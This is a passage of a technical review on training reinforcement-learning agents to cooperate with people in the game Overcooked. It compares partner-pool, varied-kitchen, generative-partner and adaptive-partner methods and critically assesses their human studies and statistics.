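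The agents did behave differently during the games. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, only the Hidden-Utility agent correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already contained some, on average 1.41 times a game. In Coordination Ring, volunteers complained most about players blocking each other, and only the Hidden-Utility agent made way for them. The retrained Fictitious Co-Play agent tended to wait by the pot with a plate and would not let people past. But in the 2021 study, Fictitious Co-Play had the best movement of any agent, so its ranking on movement may depend on how researchers implement the method and which agents they compare it with.

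Bansal et al. (2024), in *Cognitive Bias for Human-AI Ad Hoc Teamwork*, similarly build known human biases into the partner pool and report better results in Overcooked than with pools that lack them.

### Whether the agent cooperates or just works alongside

A team's score does not reveal whether two players helped each other or each cooked alone. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, propose a measure of the difference. They describe every action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before a player can take it, and its effects, the facts it makes true. An interdependence is a pair of actions by different players in which one supplies what the other needs:

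$$\mathrm{add}(a_j^{\,t})\subseteq \mathrm{pre}(a_i^{\,t+k}),\qquad i\neq j.$$

Here player $j$ acts at time $t$, and player $i$ acts $k$ steps later. "Add" means the facts an action makes true, and "pre" means its preconditions. For example, $j$ puts an onion on the counter and $i$ picks it up.

An interdependence is constructive if it meets two conditions. First, the object must end up as part of the team's goal, as an onion does when it goes into a soup. Second, the giver must never get the object back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before, so passing one onion back and forth does not count. An extended version of *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) applies the same definition to rescue teams, in which a firefighter might hand a nurse a medical kit.

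The researchers tested four agents, each trained with a different pool method: Fictitious Co-Play, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, the maximum-entropy method of Zhao and colleagues, and COLE. The agents played in Forced Coordination, where players have to cooperate, and in Counter Circuit, where each player can manage alone. The researchers recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study. The table shows average results with people. An offer is an object the person puts where the agent could use it.

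| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive interdependencies | Offers ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive interdependencies | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| Maximum entropy | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

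In Counter Circuit, score was only weakly correlated with the number of constructive interdependencies ($r=0.19$). COLE's teams scored highest while exchanging about two useful objects a game. Biswas and colleagues conclude that score alone is a poor measure of cooperation when players can complete the task without cooperating.

The strong correlation in Forced Coordination ($r=0.81$) is less informative because the kitchen's layout nearly guarantees it. Every soup needs three onions and a dish from the other side of the counter. The best team with the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 100 points, which is five soups at the usual 20 points each, with 20 constructive interdependencies, or exactly four per soup.

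The measure also leaves out cooperation that involves no exchange, such as making way for someone or filling a different pot. It counts an onion as an offer even if the person only put it down to free their hands, so the table may overstate how many real offers the agents ignored.

A test with a scripted partner avoids this uncertainty about intentions, because the partner was programmed to keep putting onions on the counter of Counter Circuit for the agent to collect. The Fictitious Co-Play and Hidden-Utility agents ignored all of the onions, COLE ignored 89%, and the maximum-entropy agent ignored 76%. This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that their Hidden-Utility agent passed onions over the counter with people more often than its rivals did. The two studies may have used differently trained versions of the agent.

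The Fictitious Co-Play result fits the idea that an agent trained with weak partners learns to manage without help. Some people notice this and dislike it. One participant in the 2021 study preferred partners who accepted tomatoes and plates from them over those who only worked independently.

The 2026 results also show that a human proxy can be misleading. When paired with learned human models in Counter Circuit, the Hidden-Utility agent scored highest, at 160, and COLE and Fictitious Co-Play tied for last at 100. With people, COLE came first and the Hidden-Utility agent third, while Fictitious Co-Play fell to 23. Slower human play could lower every score but would not by itself change the order. With so few participants, chance could account for some of the change in order.

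Biswas and colleagues suggest that these agents rarely discover cooperation in training because they can also succeed without it. An agent that leaves an onion on the counter gains nothing until its partner learns to pick it up, so both drift towards working alone. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers added a bonus for constructive interdependencies to the reward,

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+0.3\,r_{\text{teaming}}.$$

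Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play, maximum entropy and Hidden-Utility Self-Play all cooperated more with the bonus, and their task scores stayed about the same. The bonus required no human data, which suggests that part of the problem lies in what training rewards, not in how humanlike the partners are. The reported results for these agents come only from training, so it is still unknown whether they would accept more onions from a person.

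## Whether Overcooked agents fail because of people or unfamiliar situations

Agents that score well with copies of themselves often score badly with people, and there are two main explanations. One is that the agents have no experience of human behaviour, so they expect the wrong things from a human partner. The other, which Carroll and colleagues considered in 2019, is that any unfamiliar partner, human or not, leads the agents into situations they have never practised. Which explanation is right matters for training, because a computer can easily generate new situations, while data on human behaviour has to be collected from people.

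Failures caused by unfamiliar situations and failures caused by how people behave can look the same during a game. Suppose an agent and a person meet head-on in a ring-shaped kitchen and neither moves. The agent may never have met anyone head-on, because the copies of itself it trained with always went round in the same direction as it did. Or it may have met those copies head-on thousands of times, and they always backed away, so it waits for the person to do the same.

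The value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_b p(b\mid s)\,q(s,a,b),$$

where $p(b\mid s)$ is the probability that the partner does $b$, and $q(s,a,b)$ is the score the team can expect afterwards. An agent that has never been in $s$ has poor estimates of all of this. An agent that has practised $s$ only with its copies may have good estimates for a copy and bad ones for a person, because a person's $p(b\mid s)$ is different. Practice in more situations cures the lack of experience, but it doesn't teach the agent what people do.

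### Practising from other agents' situations

*OvercookedV2* uses a guessing game to illustrate how unfamiliar situations can make agents fail. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons. Each button has two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one for a dog. Bob sees the lit bulb and guesses the animal. The players don't need to agree on a code, since odd always means dog. Yet pairs that learned by self-play failed with new partners, because each Bob had only learned about the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob who trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

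The researchers then tested whether the same problem explains failures in the five original kitchens. They trained ten agents separately by self-play, and another ten by self-play that started partway through games. To get the starting points, they had all the agents in the second group play one another and saved every tenth situation. They repeated this ten times during training. Each agent learned only from games with a copy of itself, so the agents could not develop shared conventions.

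The table shows average scores in the three kitchens where ordinary self-play agents had trouble with each other. In the other two kitchens, they scored almost the same with each other as with copies of themselves.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with a copy | With other agents | Varied starts: with a copy | With other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
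| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

*OvercookedV2* concludes that poor coverage of game situations causes most of the failures. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, where training from varied starting situations closed nearly 90% of the gap between agents' scores with copies of themselves and their scores with other agents. It closed 58% of the gap in Counter Circuit and only 40% in Coordination Ring. The 40% figure understates the benefit, because scores with other agents doubled while scores with copies also rose. Still, a gap of 71 points remained, more than the points earned for three soups. Conflicting conventions could explain the remaining gap, or the agents may have needed even more varied practice.

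The test was also easier than playing with a stranger. The starting situations came from games among the same ten agents that later played together in the test, so each agent had practised in positions its test partners had helped create. A human partner would create different ones. All the reported tests used only agents, and the evidence from human play is the informal observation that the 2019 agents get stuck when someone leaves plates on the counters.

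### Kitchens where practice is not enough

*OvercookedV2* also introduces kitchens where one player can see which soup to make and the other can't. Delivering the wrong soup loses points. In some of these kitchens, the informed player can press a button that displays the recipe, for a small penalty. Agents trained by self-play avoid the penalty by inventing a code, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter. Other kitchens have no button, but the players find out whether each delivery was correct, so they could work out a code as they play. In a third group, the uninformed player has to infer the recipe from what the other player puts in the pot.

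Varied starts helped much less with invented codes. In the simpler kitchen with a recipe button, self-play agents scored 154 with copies of themselves and −55 with other agents. With varied starts, the score with other agents rose only to −17. In the simpler kitchen with delivery feedback, it rose from −81 to −55. Even if an agent has often seen an onion on the middle counter, it can't infer from that what a new partner means by putting one there.

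Inferring the recipe from the pot was easier, because the ingredients show which recipe is being made. In the simpler kitchen of this kind, varied starts raised the agents' score with other agents from 36 to 112, though they still scored 170 with copies of themselves. Fictitious Co-Play's average score with other agents was positive in all six new kitchens but never above 46. Its pool of training partners was fairly small, and a larger one might have done better.

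These results show that some coordination problems remain after an agent has practised in many situations, but not how serious those problems are with people. A person might press the recipe button without being asked, or might do as badly as another agent at interpreting an agent's coded signals.

### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

A more direct way to test the situations explanation is to give an agent much more varied practice, without any new partners, and see how it does with people. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, did this by training an agent with a copy of itself in a huge variety of kitchens. Their program takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens, places the pots, ingredients, plates and serving counters at random, and makes sure the players can still cook and serve soup.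 It can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M}}\left[J_m(\pi,\pi)\right],$$

where $m$ is a kitchen drawn from the set $\mathcal{M}$ and $J_m$ is the average score in it. The researchers left the five original kitchens out of training and used them for testing.

The study had 80 participants, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring. The agent trained in varied kitchens had not trained in either of these, while its main rivals had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. It still scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play ($p<.001$), but lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict the partner's moves.

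People still gave the agents trained in varied kitchens the best ratings. They rated a version with some extra practice in the test kitchen significantly higher than E3T, and the original version collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it kept out of people's way even when that meant scoring fewer points, and that it may have adapted to people who followed a poor strategy.

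This is good evidence that an agent can become a decent partner for people without human data or a pool of partners. But it doesn't completely isolate the effect of new situations, because varying the kitchen also varies what the partner does. A copy that carries onions clockwise in one kitchen may pass them over a counter in the next.

### Varying both

Jha and colleagues also tried varying both the kitchen and the partner during training, by adding E3T's random partner actions. In tests with other agents in the original kitchens, the average score fell from 131 to 28. They attribute the drop to the extra noise and suggest that the combination needs larger networks and more training.

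Zhang and colleagues later found a combination that worked. They trained an agent with Fictitious Co-Play in varied kitchens, using six self-play partners saved at an early, middle and late stage of training. The agent also learned to predict the next situation in the game, which requires some expectation of what the partner will do.

When paired with human proxies, this agent had the highest average score of any method across the five original kitchens, none of which it had trained in. It also had the highest average score in tests with 73 people in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. People rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way than the other agents. These tests with people included the 2025 agent trained in varied kitchens but not E3T, which had outscored that agent in the earlier human study.

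The gain over the 2025 agent could come from the partners, the prediction task or both. Zhang and colleagues found that scores with other agents fell clearly when they removed the prediction task, but they didn't test that version with people.

The partner pool wasn't unusually varied either. The researchers measured how much partners' choices differed in the same situations, on a scale where 0 means all partners act alike. Across the original kitchens, the new pool averaged 0.30, Fictitious Co-Play 0.31, and the most varied pool 0.43. The new agent outscored agents trained with more varied pools, which suggests that varied kitchens or the prediction task contributed a lot.

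The agent learned to distinguish partners by skill. A simple classifier could predict from the agent's internal state whether its partner was an early, middle or late copy. In games with people, the players classified as late copies reported the most Overcooked experience on average. The match was loose, but it suggests that partly trained agents have something in common with human beginners, despite the differences that Biswas and colleagues found.

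### What human recordings add

None of these methods used human data to train the agent. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared human and simulated sources of partners in the same human study. Its method, GAMMA, learns a space of playing styles from recorded games and can produce new partners with styles between those in the recordings.

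GAMMA uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder turns a recorded game $\tau$ into 16 numbers, $z$, that summarise how the player behaved. The decoder predicts the player's next action from $z$ and the game so far. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t\mid z,\tau_{0..t-1})\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right).$$

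The sum rewards accurate predictions of the player's actions $a_t$. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the encoded styles close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw from it gives the decoder a usable style. In each practice game, the new agent plays with a partner whose style $z$ is newly drawn. That partner can keep one style for the whole game, which avoids the 2019 clone's weakness of blending everyone's habits.

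When human recordings are scarce, GAMMA can first learn its styles from 100,000 simulated games. It then adjusts the decoder using the human games, averages their $z$ values, and samples new partners near that average.

The GAMMA study tested nine agents with 80 people in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and the new Multi-strategy Counter. In the new kitchen, players can make onion or tomato soup, and adding the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. The table compares agents that trained directly with each source of partners to agents that trained with partners GAMMA generated from the same source. For human recordings, training directly means training with a clone of the recorded players, as in the 2019 study.

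| Source of partners | Counter Circuit: direct | GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter: direct | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| *Diverse Conventions* | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum entropy | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum entropy and human recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

With simulated sources, GAMMA always gave a higher average score, though the difference wasn't significant in Counter Circuit with the maximum-entropy pool. But it couldn't supply behaviour missing from its source. The *Diverse Conventions* pool had no partners that used tomatoes, so GAMMA's version had none either, and agents trained on either one did badly in the kitchen with two soups.

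The agent trained only with clones built from human recordings scored well below the agent trained with the maximum-entropy pool in Counter Circuit, but well above it in Multi-strategy Counter (85 to 64). This difference fits the human-behaviour explanation, because an agent needs a better idea of its partner's intentions in Multi-strategy Counter, where the partner could be making either soup.

Combining simulated and human games gave the highest average score in both kitchens. The paper's text reports leads of 60% and 43% over the best earlier methods, but the scores in its table show leads of about 20% and 9%. In Multi-strategy Counter, the lead over the clone-trained agent was not statistically significant ($p=.43$).

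The most informative comparison is between GAMMA with the maximum-entropy pool alone and GAMMA with human recordings added. The average rose with the recordings from 81 to 91 in one kitchen and from 88 to 93 in the other, but Liang and colleagues report no significance test. Agents that used human data also trained for 150 million steps, compared with 100 million for the others, so the extra training might account for some of the gain.

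Tests with human proxies would not have shown the benefit of combining both sources in Counter Circuit. The agent that combined them scored no higher than the clone-trained agent when paired with a proxy, but with people it scored 91 to the other agent's 54. As in the 2019 study, the proxy test favoured the agent that had trained with a clone.

### Searching for difficult partners

GAMMA picks its partners at random, so an agent may spend much of its training with styles it can already handle. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, added a program that searches the same kind of style space for partners the agent still plays badly with. They call the method GOAT. A search for the lowest team score would be easy to satisfy with a partner that stands in a corner, and when the researchers tried such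 a search for comparison, it did find partners like this. GOAT instead looks for the highest regret,

$$J(\pi_z,\pi_z)-J(\pi,\pi_z),$$

where $\pi_z$ is a partner with style $z$ and $\pi$ is the agent in training. A partner that stands still scores nothing with its own copy, so it can't produce a positive regret. A partner that plays well with its copy but badly with the agent produces a high one. The decoder stays frozen during the search, so the program can choose among the learned styles but can't teach a partner to sabotage the game.

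Regret could also steer training away from human beginners. Two beginners may score 20 together, while one beginner and a helpful agent could score 80. Regret with such a partner would be low even if the agent's help was far from perfect, so the search would be unlikely to choose that partner.

In tests with a human proxy, GOAT outscored all four rivals trained with simulated partners, in both Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. In tests with 40 people, it scored 38% above the previous best method in Multi-strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit, its score was not significantly different from GAMMA's or the maximum-entropy method's, so its lead with the proxy did not carry over to people. Chaudhary and colleagues think all three were close to the best possible score there. But in Liang and colleagues' study, adding human recordings produced a significantly higher score than the maximum-entropy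 method in the same kitchen, so there may have been room to improve.

The reported significance levels are hard to believe. One comparison in the GOAT study has a $p$-value of about $10^{-180}$, which is implausible with 40 participants unless the analysis treated many measurements from the same person as independent. The large lead in Multi-strategy Counter may well be real, but it is less certain than it appears from the statistics.

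GOAT's styles came only from simulated games, and its human study didn't include the version of GAMMA that used human recordings. Its success therefore shows that better use of simulated partners can improve play with people, but not whether human recordings would have helped further.

### Blocking the usual route

A simpler method also improved play with people without using human data. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, make training partners avoid particular situations. The program picks a situation $\tilde{s}$ from earlier games and gives the partner a penalty that grows as the game gets closer to it. With one blocked situation, the partner's reward is

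$$\tilde r=r-\frac{\alpha}{\lVert s-\tilde s\rVert+\epsilon},$$

where $r$ is the usual reward, $s$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A partner that loses points for using the upper corridor has a reason to learn the lower one. The program gradually stops blocking situations that the partner needs in order to cook at all, such as picking up a plate. The agent itself trains on the ordinary game score, half the time with a copy and half with partners avoiding blocked situations.

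In Counter Circuit, agents trained this way averaged 168 points when paired with agents from separate training runs. Without the blocked partners, the average fell to 38. With human proxies, the full method scored highest in all five original kitchens.

It also scored highest in all five kitchens when paired with 40 people, who each played 35 one-minute games with seven types of agent. People collided least per delivery with its agents and rated them best for teamwork. Averaged over the kitchens, its teams delivered 2.9 soups per game. E3T's teams delivered 2.6, and GAMMA's and Fictitious Co-Play's each delivered 1.4.

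The comparison with E3T is the most informative about blocking, because Kang and colleagues also used E3T's random partner actions and its prediction of the partner's moves. The two methods differed by 0.3 soups a game. Kang and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each kitchen, which may have given their method an advantage.

### How to separate the explanations

Lack of practice in unfamiliar situations is the better explanation for complete breakdowns, like those that stray plates caused. It also explains why agents work better with people after training in varied kitchens or with blocked partners, even though nothing in that training specifically resembles a person. Lack of experience with human behaviour is a more plausible explanation when the best move depends on the partner's intentions, as it does when there are two possible soups. The gains from adding human recordings to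 GAMMA also support this second explanation, but longer training may have contributed to them.

The human studies can't settle the matter because each method changes both things at once. A partner that takes a new route creates new situations, and a new kitchen makes a copy behave differently. Researchers could separate the two by training four kinds of agent for the same number of steps:

| Practice games begin | Partner is a copy of the agent | Partner is a model of human styles |
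|---|---|---|
| At the usual starting point | Ordinary self-play | Human behaviour only |
| In situations from human games | Human situations only | Both |

The method from *OvercookedV2* could supply the varied starts, using recordings of people instead of games between agents. GAMMA could supply the human-style partners. All four kinds of agent would then play with new people.

If unfamiliar situations are the main problem, agents that practised with copies of themselves, starting from situations taken from human games, should do about as well as agents that also had human-style partners. If human behaviour matters separately, the agents with human-style partners should do better. This comparison wouldn't fully separate the two causes, because a human-style partner also leads the agent into new situations during the game. A further group could start from equally varied situations taken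 from games between agents, to test whether the situations need to come from people.

The experiment should include a kitchen where only one player can see the recipe. Agents with plenty of practice may do well with people in the original kitchens, whatever their training partners were like. With a hidden recipe, the agents would also have to work out what a person means by putting an onion on the counter.

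## People who adapt to the AI over repeated rounds of Overcooked

In mutual adaptation, a person and an AI partner adjust to each other at the same time, so each may be adapting to behaviour that the other is about to drop. Carroll and colleagues observed the human side of this in 2019, when players learned their agents' habits. The frozen partners in most training pools carry nothing over from one game to the next, so agents trained with them get no practice at mutual adaptation.

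### When both partners give way

Suppose a person and an agent can make a lettuce salad or a tomato salad, and each salad needs an ingredient from both of them. They make one salad per game and choose at the same time. In the first game, the person picks lettuce and the agent picks tomato, so they get nothing. The table shows the next three games if both partners copy the other's last choice, and if only the person does.

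| Game | Both copy: person | Both copy: agent | Only the person copies: person | Only the person copies: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lettuce | Tomato | Lettuce | Tomato |
| 2 | Tomato | Lettuce | Tomato | Tomato |
| 3 | Lettuce | Tomato | Tomato | Tomato |
| 4 | Tomato | Lettuce | Tomato | Tomato |

Two accommodating partners never make a salad, while an accommodating person and a stubborn agent make three.

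Real people switch only some of the time. If the person switches after a mismatch with probability $\alpha$ and the agent with probability $q$, they agree in the next game when exactly one of them switches. The probability of that is

$$\alpha(1-q)+q(1-\alpha)=\alpha+q(1-2\alpha).$$

The agent should stay where it is when $\alpha$ is above one half, because a higher $q$ then makes agreement less likely, and it should switch when $\alpha$ is below one half. If the person switches 90% of the time, staying leads to agreement 90% of the time and switching only 10%. To be a good partner, the agent therefore needs to know how likely the person is to switch.

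### Estimating how readily a person switches

Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model*, built this probability into a robot's planning. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) explains the model with a person and a robot carrying a table, which they can turn clockwise or anticlockwise. Each way of turning is a mode, a rule that gives both partners' actions in every situation. If the two are following different modes, the person switches to the robot's mode at the next step with probability $\alpha$, called the person's adaptability. The memory is bounded because the person judges the robot's mode only from the last $k$ steps, since people in a fast task have little time to consider more.

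The robot doesn't know $\alpha$ at first, but it can learn about it by insisting on its own direction and seeing whether the person switches. Suppose half of all people switch 90% of the time and the other, stubborn half switch 10% of the time. The robot keeps turning clockwise for one step, and the person doesn't switch. The probability that this person is in the stubborn half is now $0.9/(0.9+0.1)$, or 90%, so the robot does better by giving way.

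*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports experiments in which people carried objects with a robot, moved around one or shared control of one. Teams did significantly better when the robot allowed for the person's adaptation than when it only adapted to the person, because many people adapted. People gave both kinds of robot comparable trust ratings. In the 2016 study, people trusted the robot that allowed for their adaptation more than one that followed its best plan regardless of how adaptable they were, though the difference was barely significant ($p=.048$).

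The model represents adapting as copying the robot, but people also adapt in other ways. For example, the Cramped Room players who kept a corner clear for their agent did not start using its route themselves. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* covers such cases with a separate model, in which the person responds to the robot without imitating it.

### Partners that defeat every learner

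A partner with a short memory is easy to learn about. If someone considers only the last three games, an agent can choose tomato for three games and then see how that person will always respond to tomato. But someone else might go by the agent's whole record and prepare for whatever it has chosen most often. After ten games of lettuce, the agent would have to choose tomato eleven times before this person switched. A fair trial of a new choice therefore takes longer when the two have already played many games together.

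Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that no learning method can cope with every partner of this general kind. Their two players, Alice and Bob, repeat the same game forever. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy. Her regret is

$$R=\max_{e}V(e,\phi)-V(\pi,\phi),$$

where $V$ is the long-run average score, $\phi$ is Bob's strategy, $\pi$ is Alice's way of learning and $e$ is a fixed choice, such as always making tomato salad. If her regret is zero, she does as well as if she had known the best fixed choice from the start.

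Alice will have regrets if Bob holds grudges. For example, one Bob might make lettuce salad with her for 2 points a game, but switch permanently to a safe dish worth 1 point if she ever chooses tomato. Another Bob might do the same with the ingredients reversed. Alice doesn't know which Bob she has and can't undo a wrong first choice, so she can only pick at random. She then averages 1.5 points a game with either Bob, when the right choice would have earned 2.

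The main theorem excludes grudges. It covers only partners with whom each fixed choice has the same long-run value whatever happened earlier, so Alice can always recover from a mistake. She can still fail, because Bob can make her wait before he matches her choice. If she eventually settles on one choice, Bob may be someone who would have matched a different one if she had tried it later. If she never stops trying alternatives, Bob can always hold out a little longer than she does. When the players have $N$ choices and score 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, there is always some Bob with whom her regret is at least

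$$\frac12\left(\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as we like. That is about 0.06 with three recipes, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of recipes grows.

This result concerns the worst possible Bob, a strange partner who knows exactly how Alice learns and whose strategy is designed to frustrate her. For some learning methods, that strategy may even be one that no computer could carry out, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether the theorem holds without such strategies. The proof shows that a learner has to assume something about how its partner adapts, but it doesn't show that learning to work with people is impossible.

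One assumption Loftin and Oliehoek suggest is a hierarchy in which players at the bottom never adapt, players one level up respond as well as they can to those at the bottom, and so on. They left finding a method with guarantees for such partners to future work.

### Training partners in levels

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) builds a hierarchy of this kind for Overcooked. In its kitchen, a counter separates two cooks who can make any of three salads. Every salad needs one ingredient from each side, so the cooks have to settle on the same salad without talking. A game lasts 40 steps and produces one salad or none. A round is five games in a row with the same partner.

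The researchers wrote the lowest level by hand as three programs, each of which makes one particular salad by the shortest route and ignores its partner. They trained a set of adaptive partners with all three programs. An adaptive partner has to work out which salad the program is making from its movements, and it remembers earlier games in the round. The researchers then froze ten adaptive partners and trained the agent with them. Because the frozen partners remember earlier games, they can still behave differently in the fifth game than in the first.

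Two agents that learn together develop private conventions. Agents trained this way succeeded in every game with their own partners but in only 19% of games with agents from other pairs. Freezing each level before training the next prevents this, because a frozen partner can't help invent a convention. Joint training would be simpler, though, and would also expose each agent to a partner that changes.

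Biswas and colleagues tested six agent designs, which differ mainly in how they track their partner. One of them, PACE, learns to identify which training partner it is playing with. After ordinary training with the scripted cooks, the rival designs succeeded in about 95% of games with those cooks. The table shows how often each design succeeded with new adaptive partners.

| Agent design | Trained with scripted cooks | Trained with adaptive partners |
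|---|---|---|
| NestRL's own design | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |

Every design improved, so the benefit comes from the training, not from a particular network. The training had a similar benefit in a second game, in which two players have to pick up fruit together.

### Adapting or just going first

Most of the improvement in the salad kitchen may come simply from the agent with nested training committing to a salad first, rather than from adaptation. The adaptive partners had learned from fixed scripts, so they learned to wait and follow. In 86% of games with a script, they committed to a salad only after the script had. An agent with ordinary training has learned from the same scripts, so it and an adaptive partner tend to wait for each other. The agent with nested training committed first in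 about 80% of games, compared with 23% to 46% for the rival designs. When it went first, its partner's first ingredient usually belonged to the same salad.

If the test mainly rewards going first, a program that never adapts should also do well. The adaptive partners trained with the scripted cooks, and agents trained this way succeeded with those cooks about 95% of the time. A script that always makes tomato and carrot salad would therefore probably match or beat the nested agent's 82% with the adaptive partners. GPT-6.1, a language model with no training in the game, scored 89% with them.

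The choice of test partners may also have exaggerated the gap. The researchers picked training and test partners that scored badly with each other. This makes the test partners unfamiliar to the nested agent, but it also favours partners that fail when both players are followers. The 63% figure comes from such a pairing.

A larger kitchen gives better evidence of adaptation. It has six salads, and each partner can make only two, so an agent that always tries to make the same salad fails with most partners. The nested agent succeeded in 77% of games, compared with 28% to 41% for the rivals, which had ordinary training, and 33% for GPT-6.1.

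In this kitchen, the agent often picks up an ingredient and holds it while watching how the partner reacts. Partners who could use that ingredient picked up one of their own after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for partners who couldn't. The agent used this information, but not very well. When its first ingredient was wrong for the partner, it changed to a suitable one 61% of the time, and only 21% of those games succeeded. It scored well overall because its first ingredient was right in 87% of games. Biswas and colleagues did not give the rival designs nested training in this kitchen, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the design.

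### Ten games with each agent

The study with people used the smaller kitchen, where anyone can make any salad. The researchers recruited 25 people through Prolific. After a practice game and two rounds with rule-based partners, each person played two rounds with the nested agent and two with PACE, in an order that varied between people. The two rounds with each agent consisted of ten games and took less than seven minutes.

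Teams with the nested agent delivered a salad in 79.6% of games, compared with 52.0% for teams with PACE ($p=.024$). The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 51 percentage points for the difference, so its size is very uncertain. People also felt less rushed with the nested agent and rated it more adaptive (4.4 versus 2.6 on a seven-point scale).

Here, PACE had trained only with the scripted cooks. In simulation, nested training raised it to 83%, level with NestRL's design, so it might have done much better with people too. The two agents share most of their network, so the difference in training is the most likely reason for the gap. Testing the same design with both kinds of training would have shown whether it was.

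The delivery rate with the nested agent also rose over the five games of a round, while the rate with PACE stayed about level, a significant difference in trend ($p=.008$). Biswas and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent adapting to the person. But the person may just as well have noticed that the agent tends to choose first and started following it. Their analysis of who led and who followed covers only games between artificial players, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

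General practice at the game is a less likely cause. The order of agents varied, so people who were just getting faster should have improved with PACE as well. This isn't conclusive, because working faster doesn't raise the score while two cooks are making different salads, and practice may only help once they agree on a recipe.

The study provides little evidence about how people adapt to an agent they have played with for longer. Its materials describe the four main rounds as having four different AI partners, although each agent played two of them. People who believed that description had no reason to use what they had learned about an agent when they played with it again.

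The adaptive partners also lack much of what people might do over a longer period. They never get faster at chopping, get bored or insist on a favourite salad after several failures. People may try to lead an agent that is trying to lead them, and none of these partners learned from a partner that could be led. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may adapt by processes other than the reasoning their hierarchy assumes, and they plan to base future partners on human data. Even without such data, the nested agent did better with people, so synthetic partners that follow a lead may already be enough for short sessions in a kitchen like this one.

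### Agents that adjust during play

Another approach is to train an agent to work out quickly what its current partner is like. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on games between 36 varied artificial partners and agents that had each learned a best response to one of them. CooT takes the last five games as input and predicts what a best-response agent would do next. Its parameters don't change during play, so it adapts only through those five games.

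CooT averaged 69 points a game across five kitchens with unfamiliar artificial partners, compared with 56 for the best agent trained directly with a partner pool. The researchers then tested how CooT copes with a change of partner in Coordination Ring, a kitchen where it had no advantage. They replaced its artificial partner with another after several games. One partner tended to keep moving, one tended to stand still, and one avoided picking up dishes. CooT took one to six games, 3.7 on average, to reach its usual score with the new partner.

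CooT may not need to detect the change of partner to make its slowest recoveries. After five games with the new partner, its input no longer includes the old one, and that alone would produce a recovery in the sixth game. The recoveries in one or two games are more impressive, but they all involved the partner that avoided dishes, and the other partner may have called for similar behaviour.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, which can adjust within a single game. Like GAMMA, it learns a space of playing styles from recorded games, in this case all between artificial players. It then groups the styles into a small number of types and trains an agent that receives the partner's type as an input. During play, each type predicts the partner's next action, and the program shifts weight towards the types that predict well. For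 type $c$ out of $K$, the new weight is

$$w_c'=(1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_c\,p_c^{\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j^{\eta}}+\frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that type $c$ gave to the action the partner actually took, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Here $\alpha$ is the share of the total weight that the program spreads equally over all types after every action, and has nothing to do with a person's adaptability.

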